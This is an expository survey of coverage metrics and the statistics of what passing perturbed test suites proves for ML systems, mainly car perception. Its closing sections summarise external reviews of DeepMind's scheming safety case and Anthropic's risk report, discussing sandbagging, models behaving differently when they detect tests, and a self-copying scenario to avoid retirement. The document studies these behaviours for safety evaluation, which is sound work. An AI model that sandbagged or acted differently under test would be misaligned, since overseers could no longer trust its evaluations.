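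For vehicles, the list of conditions usually comes from the operational design domain, and ISO 34503 supplies standard headings for it. In *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues (2024) add trigger conditions, which are conditions inside the domain, such as heavy rain, that can cause errors. They design augmentations for particular trigger conditions. For example, they use a depth map to make synthetic fog wrap around the objects in a scene.

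In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for data that are both complete and representative, two properties that a checklist does not distinguish. Complete data sufficiently cover the operational design domain, while representative data have roughly the same mix of conditions as real operation. If a tenth of landings happen in fog, a data set with one foggy landing in 10,000 includes fog but is far from representative.

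A list of surroundings also leaves out events. In 2015, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed situation coverage for autonomous robots, which counts the situations a robot must handle, including the actions of other things around it. A domain with three road types, four kinds of weather and two light levels has 24 settings, so a suite with one test in each of 18 settings covers 75% of them. If any of five events can occur in each setting, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in, there are 120 situations. If each test contains one event, the same suite covers 15% of them.

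Testing conditions one at a time finds faults. In *Combinatorial Software Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of the failures in one web server. The other 60% needed two or more values together, and a test suite can cover every condition on a list without including any of those combinations. The listed conditions may also be too broad. A test with light snowfall over a wet black road counts as covering "snow", but the camera's difficulty is with snow that hides the lane markings.

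### Combinations of conditions

Software testers have measured coverage of combinations for decades, and much of the work comes from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012) take each group of $t$ conditions and calculate the share of its possible settings that appear in at least one test. For example, ten yes/no conditions form 45 pairs with four settings each (both absent, both present, or either one alone), so there are 180 pairwise settings to cover.

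A cautious developer might start from a clear day and switch on one condition at a time, which takes 11 tests. The clear day covers 45 settings, one for each pair. Switching on darkness changes the nine pairs that include darkness, so each of the ten further tests adds nine new settings. The total is 135 out of 180, or 75%. In general, this strategy covers a share

$$\frac{1+t}{2^t}$$

of the $t$-way settings, which is 50% for groups of three. It never includes two conditions at once, so fog at night is missing however carefully the developer tests fog and night separately.

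Six well-chosen tests cover every pair of ten conditions. Test 1 is the clear day, with every condition absent. Each condition is present in three of the other five tests, and there are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, so every condition gets a different three. Any two conditions occur together in at least one test, because two sets of three tests chosen from five must overlap. Each also occurs without the other, because their sets differ, and both are absent in test 1. According to a theorem in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011), six tests can cover at most ten yes/no conditions in this way.

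| Test suite | Tests | Pairwise settings | Three-way settings | All 1,024 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All absent, then all present | 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| One change at a time | 11 | 75% | 50% | 1.1% |
| Six chosen tests | 6 | 100% | 69% | 0.6% |
| Full three-way design | 13 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |

The 13-test design is from *Combinatorial Software Testing*. In the smaller suite of six, each test except the clear day combines six conditions, which makes a failure harder to trace and may make some of the scenes impossible. For example, darkness and low sun cannot occur together, so the developer would have to drop that setting from the count and redesign the tests around it.

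"Coverage" is also ambiguous within this method. Kuhn and colleagues define a stricter version that counts a pair only when all four of its settings appear. On that definition, the 11 one-at-a-time tests have 0% coverage instead of 75%.

### Do covered combinations work?

Evidence from ordinary software strongly supports testing combinations of conditions. Studies cited in *Combinatorial Software Testing* found that pairwise tests could identify 50% to 97% of faults, and none of the failures it reviewed took more than six conditions to trigger. One medical device failed only when four particular conditions occurred together. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that when tests pass, testers can be confident that the software works correctly for the input combinations those tests cover.

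That conclusion is much weaker for a trained model. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many software faults are deterministic, so a test set needs only one instance of the combination that triggers a fault. A model learns from repetition, so one example of fog at night may have almost no effect on it. In their pilot study, adding more data did not always correct the effects of an uneven mix of combinations.

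In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues checked whether combinations missing from the training data predict errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by its digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region in a map produced by an autoencoder, a network that compresses images. They counted an image as covered if every pair of its values had appeared in training.

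| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the rotated images that training lacked | Accuracy on covered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 24% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% |

The share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training images was the same at 15 degrees, where the network was nearly always right, as at 75 degrees, where it was usually wrong. Cody and colleagues found their correlation by measuring the reverse, the share of pairs in the training images that were missing from the rotated images. This share rose steadily from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. A developer can compute it only with a sample of the new conditions.

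Their method was better at identifying difficult images. Among images rotated by 45 degrees, accuracy was 18% on those with a missing pair and 49% on covered ones. But coverage did not guarantee accuracy. More than two-thirds of the images rotated by 90 degrees counted as covered, yet the network misread about four in five of them. When the researchers removed the autoencoder region from the list of conditions, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because loops and ink hardly change with rotation.

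Covering more combinations in training seems to help. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), robots trained on few tasks did poorly on new ones even when every part of the instructions had appeared in training. Even after accounting for the size of the training set, the number of familiar pairs in a new task helped to explain success. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on some combinations of attributes and tested them on others. In one setting, accuracy on the unseen combinations rose from 38% to 100% as the share of combinations in training rose from 25% to 75%. For shape and number, however, the generator drew the right shape in only 10% of unseen combinations even at 75% coverage.

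A tester can also predict the results for combinations without running them. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) divide each of three perturbations into six levels, including zero, which gives 216 combinations. Their tool runs the 91 that involve at most two perturbations and trains a second model on the results to predict the other 125. The simpler method of multiplying the separate success rates overestimates how well Fei and colleagues' robots did when two conditions changed together. Across five image and language tasks, the tool's estimates of overall robustness were within 7%, but errors reached about 11 percentage points where all three perturbations were strong. Arif and colleagues state that the tool only explores perturbations the user has defined.

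### Distance in a feature space

A list forces continuous quantities such as fog density into a few categories. The alternative is to describe each scene $x$ by a set of numbers $\phi(x)$, perhaps the activations of a neural network, and count a condition as covered if some test lies close to it. With tests $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a chosen distance $r$, coverage is the probability that a scene $z$ from deployment has a test within $r$:

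$$C_r = \Pr_{z}\Big[\min_i \|\phi(z)-\phi(x_i)\| \le r\Big].$$

This requires a sample from deployment. Without one, a developer might ask how much of the space the tests fill, and in many dimensions the answer is almost none of it. Suppose 20 numbers describe a scene, and the scenes in deployment fill a ball of radius 1 around the average scene. If the tests fill a ball of half that radius, they cover

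$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

of the volume, about one millionth, despite going halfway to the edge in every direction. Tests that go 90% of the way still cover only 12%.

Real scenes are less scattered than this suggests, because their features vary together. Nightfall, for example, changes brightness, contrast, colour and sensor noise at once. If three underlying factors, such as time of day, rainfall and camera height, account for nearly all the variation in the 20 numbers, the scenes lie close to a three-dimensional surface. The region within half the radius then holds about an eighth of the volume. Scenes in deployment are also unevenly distributed, so a small region may contain most of those the car encounters.

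Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated that ImageNet photographs lie near a surface of roughly 26 to 43 dimensions, although each has 150,528 pixel values. This makes the range of images easier to cover, but it may still be hard, because in 26 dimensions, halving a ball's radius leaves about one part in 67 million of its volume. A condition that changes images in an unseen direction, such as mud covering part of the lens, may also move them off the surface.

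Distance predicts failures only if the features suit the task. Mintun and colleagues' Minimal Sample Distance was a poor predictor for brightness, and Yoo and Yoon's density did not reliably track the gains from augmentation. A network can also fail on an input very close to one it passed. In *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Saha and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that a network classified correctly until they rotated the sign by one degree.

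Measuring coverage in a feature space can also miss an important condition. A network trained to name objects may learn to ignore lighting, so a street has nearly the same features at night as at noon. Daytime tests would then appear to cover night driving, but the steering network might still fail in the dark because it uses different features.

### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, measure an augmentation policy by its effect on a model instead of by distance. Affinity compares how accurately a model trained on clean data classifies augmented validation images and the original ones. If the model gets 90% of the originals and 81% of the augmented images right, affinity is 0.9 as a ratio. A low value means the augmented images are far from what the model learned to handle.

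Diversity measures how much harder the data are to fit with the augmentation, as the ratio of final training loss with it to final training loss without it. If those losses are 0.6 and 0.2, diversity is 3. A fixed change, such as darkening every image by the same amount, can have high affinity but adds little diversity. Random noise that hides the object has low affinity, though it may be hard to fit and so have high diversity.

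Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that neither measure alone predicted a policy's benefit, and that the best policies scored well on both. They mainly compared accuracy on ordinary test images. Neither calculation uses information about deployment, so a policy of crops and colour changes would get the same scores whether the car was going to Spain or to northern Norway. A useful policy could even get a low affinity score, because a model trained in clear weather may handle realistic snow badly.

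### Activity inside the model

Software testers often measure how many lines of a program their tests have run. This is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold:

$$\mathrm{NC}_t(T) = \frac{\big|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

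Here $T$ is the test suite, $N$ is the set of neurons and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the scaled activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 lowers coverage from four neurons (67%) to one (17%).

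The original argument for neuron coverage was that it could distinguish between test suites when code coverage could not. For three digit-recognition networks, the standard set of 10,000 test images activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of neurons, which suggested that some behaviour remained untested. However, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can achieve close to 100% neuron coverage, and that testers can still find failures after that.

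Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test suite. They modified two standard methods for generating adversarial inputs, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail, so that the inputs also activated more neurons. They produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks, including two steering networks. Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of inputs that caused failures, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Test suites with higher coverage also usually had less natural images. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless.

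*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier studies were wrong to credit coverage when high-coverage suites exposed more faults. Adversarial inputs, it argues, exist almost everywhere in the space these measures divide up, so a search designed to find them will succeed regardless of coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated another sceptical study and confirmed that coverage-guided methods uncovered fewer defects than methods that follow the network's gradient.

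Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to language models. They took texts that a model classified correctly and made some harmless edits and some that changed its answer. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" caused an error. Adding the error-causing texts to the suite raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the harmless ones did, so the measures were responding to new text whether or not the model got it wrong. They were better at detecting variety, and rose as expected in 26 of 33 configurations. One newer measure, NLC, which is based on how neurons vary together, fell when the researchers added error-causing texts, so a larger suite can have lower coverage.

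Surprise adequacy is an alternative measure that compares each test with the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (2019). In one version, the surprise of an input is $a/b$, where $a$ is the distance from its activations to those of the nearest training example of the class the network predicts, and $b$ is the distance from that example's activations to those of the nearest training example of any other class. If $a=3$ and $b=6$, the surprise is 0.5, and the input is well within its predicted class. If $a=6$ and $b=3$, the surprise is 2. To calculate surprise coverage, the tester divides a range of surprise values into bins and finds the share that contain at least one test. If the range from 0 to 2 has ten bins and the tests fall in seven, coverage is 70%.

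Kim and colleagues found that networks were more likely to misclassify surprising inputs, so the measure is more clearly linked to failure than neuron coverage is. But calculating surprise coverage may not be worth the effort. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) used thousands of trained networks to compare ways of choosing which inputs to check first. They confirmed earlier evidence that simple scores based on the network's output probabilities found errors better than either neuron coverage or surprise coverage.

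Both measures can also reach full coverage when the data contain no snow. Daytime images may activate every neuron, since a white van can trigger a neuron that would also respond to a snowbank. Blurred and noisy images can fill every surprise bin, because the bins record only how unusual an input is, not what makes it unusual.

### Conditions that nobody has described

NIST suggests that measuring coverage of the input space may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate. The developer must still choose which space to measure. A developer could have covered every combination of texture, light and furniture in Sadeghi and Levine's simulated hallways without producing the reflective glass door that their drone crashed into. Feature spaces and neurons are learned from training data instead of taken from a written list, but they can also fail to distinguish a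 reflection from an open corridor.

Deployment records can help estimate how much is missing. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 journeys by the most unusual condition in each, and 40 kinds of condition appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then gives a chance of about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, that the next journey brings a new kind. It assumes that future journeys resemble past ones, so it doesn't apply when the car goes on sale in a new country. It also doesn't identify what the new condition will be, and it counts only the kinds that the engineers can tell apart.

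## What passing a perturbed test suite proves

Suppose the developer of the car camera takes 20 road scenarios and makes 25 variants of each by changing the brightness, tilt and blur. The car passes all 500 tests. To conclude that it is safe in deployment, the developer needs four premises:

1. There were enough independent tests to rule out any failure rate that matters.
2. The tests represent deployment, both in which conditions occur and in how often.
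3. The car's behaviour is stable between the tested points and beyond them.
4. The developer tested the same system that people will use, and it behaves the same way in both settings.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) sets much the same requirements for safety tests of language models, and calls them statistical sufficiency, distributional validity and structural generalisation. A strong premise can make up for a weak one. For example, if the tests were a random sample of real journeys, the developer would not need to prove stability between the tests.

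### How much 500 tests are worth

If the car fails each test independently with probability $p$, it passes all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 500 tests the bound is 0.6%. A car with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 500. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who report no complications, with the condition that $n$ is above 30.

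But the 500 tests are not independent. Variants of one junction share its layout and traffic, so a car that copes with one will probably cope with the rest. Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If $m$ results each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$, so the 500 tests carry about as much information as $500/3.4 \approx 147$ independent ones.

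| Variants of the same scenario | Equivalent independent tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 500 | 0.6% |
| Correlation 0.1 | about 147 | about 2% |
| Always agree | 20 | 14% |

The middle bound is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Two suites with the same correlation can have different chances of running without a failure. Kaur therefore advises against computing an exact bound from the reduced number of tests and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. For this suite, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. If most scenarios never fail and a few fragile ones fail on about one variant in nine, the same correlation gives a bound of about 1.7%.

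The correlation matters more than the choice of model. A clean run can't be used to estimate it, because every result is the same, so the developer has to estimate it from earlier versions of the car or from similar suites. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports figures for MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics questions, each given in ten languages. For Anthropic's models, the standard error was 1.88 times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of a question, which makes the 2,500 questions equivalent to about 700 independent ones. At the same correlation, the 500 driving tests would be equivalent to about 65 independent tests, with a bound near 4.5%.

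Language-model tests can involve much more repetition than this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as one unit, so one set of 5,200 judged responses contained only eight units. Standard corrections for grouping are unreliable when there are few groups, and *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model of the groups for small test sets.

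Adding scenarios helps far more than adding variants. If the same 500 tests cover 100 scenarios with five variants each, the design effect falls to 1.4 and the bound to about 0.8%.

All these bounds are arguably too pessimistic because they ignore what the developer already knew. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, make this point with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. Under the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. But if doctors had expected the new agent's risk to be similar to the old one's, and were 95% sure it was below 0.75%, then after the 167 patients they should be 95% sure it is below 0.11%.

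A developer with a long record with similar cars can argue in the same way. But the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior belief, and a record from dry daytime roads is weak support for a belief about driving in snow.

### Failure rates a benchmark can rule out

Whether a bound of 0.6% is good enough depends on how serious a failure would be. Kaur calculates how much evidence a clean result provides at different failure rates for benchmarks of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model produces harmful output at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. The table shows how far a clean result on 520 independent prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate.

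| Higher rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Shift in odds towards half that rate | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 times | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

So a benchmark of this size is informative about harms that occur in about 1% of responses, but nearly useless for harms that occur in 0.01%. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result could not double the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Correlated prompts increase the number needed at every rate. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms, but that for the rarest ones developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the benchmarks.

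### Results on one distribution and behaviour on another

Even a perfect bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Kaur gives a short argument for this. Let $Q$ be the test distribution and $P$ the deployment distribution, and suppose the system fails on exactly the inputs in some region $A$. If $A$ is very rare under $Q$ and very common under $P$, the system will almost certainly pass the tests and then fail most of the time in use.

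For example, suppose one test image in 100,000 shows snow, and the car fails on every snowy image and no others. It has a 99.5% chance of passing 500 random tests from $Q$. In a region where 40% of driving is in snow, it fails 40% of the time. More tests from $Q$ would eventually reveal this, but only because $Q$ contains some snow.

The developer therefore needs a linking assumption, a premise that connects results on the test distribution to behaviour in deployment. A simple one limits how much more common any condition can be in deployment than in testing. If nothing is more than $w$ times as common, then

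$$\text{failure rate under } P \;\le\; w \times \text{failure rate under } Q .$$

With $w=10$, a bound of 0.6% in testing becomes 6% in deployment. In the snow example, $w$ is 40,000.

Perturbed suites deliberately contain far more darkness and blur than ordinary driving does, so the failure rate should be higher in testing than in use. This is the best defence of an unrepresentative suite, but it is a good argument only for conditions the developer has included. A direction of perturbation missing from the suite has probability zero under $Q$, so no finite $w$ exists.

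Kaur also compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations to measure how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. Prompts within each benchmark had a textual similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. Two ways of representing the text gave almost the same result. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries.

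This comparison supports only a narrow conclusion, because benchmark prompts ask for harmful things and would resemble one another more than they resemble requests for recipes even if they were excellent tests. Kaur acknowledges that the sample covers only ordinary use, which is one part of deployment. Kaur also acknowledges that the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers write, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

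### Proving stability around a tested point

One possible link is a proof that the output cannot change between a tested input and a nearby one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such proofs for any image classifier. They add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common answer. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the answer stays the same for every change to the image that is shorter than

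$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the certified radius $R$ is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities cannot support a larger radius. For any longer change, some classifier has the same probabilities and gives a different answer.

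The guarantee covers changes in every direction, including those nobody has thought of, but only over small distances. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifiers were correct and certified on 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, brightening all 150,528 of them by one step out of 255 moves the image a distance of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5$. A certificate of radius 1 therefore does not cover this invisible change, and the mildest brightening in DeepTest was ten steps.

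Such certificates also take a lot of computation. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), smoothing took 2,000 runs of the network per image and certified correct answers on 56% of ImageNet images at a radius of only 0.14. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the method can fail to prove stability that exists.

Certificates can cover much larger changes if they are limited to a specified kind of change. For example, *TSS* (2020) applies random brightness changes instead of pixel noise, and certifies correct answers on 70.4% of ImageNet images for every brightness change up to 40%. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, it certifies 30.4%. Raising the brightness limit to 50% reduced certified accuracy only to 70.0%, which is some evidence of stability beyond the intended range.

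This is a good answer to the worry that a car might pass at brightness changes of 10 and 100 and fail at 50, but it gives no protection against other kinds of change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) warns that high certified accuracy at a fixed radius does not generally carry over to other perturbations, or to the same perturbations applied to a strongly shifted input. A certificate for a daytime image covers only images close to it, and a real photograph of the same street at night is far outside that range.

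Weather is hard to certify against because no simple formula describes how it changes the pixels. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead describes the change in words and certifies a range over which the model's prediction stays the same. The text prompt stands in for the real change, so a certificate for snow is only useful if the prompt captures snow well.

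### Modelling the shift or sampling from deployment

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a bound for a whole distribution instead of a single image. Let $\epsilon$ be the average amount by which inputs must change to turn the test distribution into the deployment distribution. If the model randomly perturbs each input before classifying it, its accuracy on the two distributions differs by at most $\psi(\epsilon)$, a function that depends on the random perturbation. For changes in brightness and saturation, with random perturbations spread evenly over a range of width $a$,

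$$\psi(\epsilon)=\min(\epsilon/a,\,1).$$

So a model with 90% accuracy in testing keeps at least 70% if the average shift is a fifth of $a$.

The theorem requires an accurate description of the shift, meaning that every deployment image must be a test image with its brightness or saturation changed and its correct answer unchanged. A real street at night differs from a daytime one in more than these two properties, so the distance $\epsilon$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work.

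A causal model can describe more complicated shifts by specifying what differs between testing and deployment and what stays the same. In Gao and colleagues' pathology work, stain colour is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a test with varied stains is relevant to a hospital that nobody sampled. Similarly, if night affects the camera only through low brightness, grain and glare, a suite that varies all three realistically is evidence about night driving. The developer has to justify the assumption that night has no other effects on the camera, usually by comparing the synthetic images with some real ones.

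The most direct way to link the tests to deployment is to sample them from deployment. The two distributions are then the same, so the zero-failure bound applies without any assumption about smoothness. Bounding the failure rate at one in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 independent journeys without a failure, and someone has to supervise the car during them. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same as they were during testing.

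Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the 2,000-run certificate with a quick check, which they calibrate on unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution. On average, at most 5% of future inputs will both pass the check and have an answer that a small perturbation has changed. This guarantee does not hold for each subgroup separately, so the errors could be concentrated in rare conditions such as snow. It also does not limit how often stable answers are wrong.

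### Testing the system that people will use

A large, representative suite can still test the wrong thing. For example, running a steering network on one recorded image at a time does not test whether the car recovers from its own errors.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe a similar gap for language models. Many safety tests consist of a short description of a situation and a question about what the model would do. Developers then deploy the model as an agent, inside software that supplies it with emails and files and carries out its commands. In their example, the test prompt explicitly states that the company will retire the model tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself. The agent would have to work this out from an email about a software update, mixed in with a fire-safety policy and chat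 messages about lunch.

They argue that the agent's inputs, possible actions, interactions and internal processing all differ from those in the test, so the test answers are unlikely to represent the agent's behaviour. Rewording the test prompt 25 times would not remove any of these differences. They describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as open and empirical.

A developer can close much of this gap by perturbing the inputs of the complete agent, with its real tools, and repeating the tests after each update. A model that recognises tests may still behave differently during them. Kaur points out that if such a model adopts a single policy once it notices a test, all the results reflect that one choice. The correlation across the suite is then close to 1, and the developer learns almost nothing from additional tests.

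### Finding failures and sensitive directions

Drawing a conclusion from a failure takes far fewer premises than drawing one from a pass. If the perturbed input is realistic and its label is correct, a single reproducible failure proves that the system can fail on inputs of that kind. Kaur's figures show how much more evidence a failure provides than a pass when harms are rare. If the harm rate is either 0.01% or half that, a clean run of 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by about 3%, while a run with one harmful response nearly doubles them. A clean run is stronger evidence than a run with one failure only when the higher rate is above about 0.13%.

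A search for the worst perturbations finds more failures than random perturbation does. In the *TSS* experiments, random changes of brightness and contrast reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 21.0%, and changes chosen to exploit its weaknesses reduced it to 9.6%. The damage also depended on the type of perturbation. On ImageNet, rotation or scaling alone did little damage to an undefended network, but the worst combinations of scaling and brightness cut its accuracy to 8.8%.

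The correlation that weakens a clean result makes comparisons between directions sharper. Miller recommends comparing two models on the same questions, because the difficulty of each question then largely cancels out. The same reasoning applies to two versions of the same road scenario. If results under each condition have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between conditions is $r$, the average difference over $n$ scenarios has variance

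$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n},$$

so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Suppose the car passes 18 of the 20 scenarios in their original lighting and nine of them after darkening. At least nine scenarios went from a pass to a failure, and since nothing else in them changed, darkness was the cause. If tilting the camera causes only one such failure, the developer should record real driving at night before spending money on new camera angles.

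## Safety arguments under outside review, and failures outside the tests

A developer who wants to release a system has to defend all of these premises together, often in a document that outsiders can examine. In 2026, outside reviewers examined two such documents from AI companies in detail. Neither is known to rely on perturbed tests, but in both the developer infers behaviour in use from results on chosen tests. That inference needs an assumption linking the two, as it does with a perturbed test suite.

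### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing objectives the developer did not intend. It claims that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm in this way. A claim about ability avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's objectives are good. The argument has two steps:

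1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The evidence is its performance on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument that took about four person-months and used a method from safety engineering. The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found gaps in both steps.

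Against step 1, the reviewers point out that people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents. Still, the CrowdStrike case shows that one change can get past ordinary controls and do severe harm.

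Their objection to step 2 is about generalisation from tests. They asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

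Barrett and colleagues present a counter-case, a structured argument that the evaluations are not enough to support the conclusion. The situational-awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped, so they provided less independent evidence than the same number of separate tests would have. DeepMind also had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Such proof is a demanding standard, but its absence matters for a claim of inability, because a model that hid its skills would get the same low scores.

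The tested system may also differ from the deployed one. The safety case does not specify whether "the model" means the language model alone or includes the tools, long-term memory and surrounding software that employees would use with it. Accumulated context and extra tools could give a deployed model abilities it lacked in the tests. The case covers "internal deployment", but it is unclear whether that means a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

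DeepMind has stated that the weaknesses it identified in its own argument are important, but that the safety case will hold in the near future. DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They applied the standards for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. They attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind.

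### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. One of its eight supporting claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, which concerns conditions that tests may have missed, is that little harm should be expected from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and that nobody has yet found. Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it believes.

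METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

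They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a reassuring result much weaker evidence. If a method returns "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, that result raises the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve. Barrett and colleagues raised the same problem with DeepMind's case, since developers are trying to build many of the abilities whose absence it relies on.

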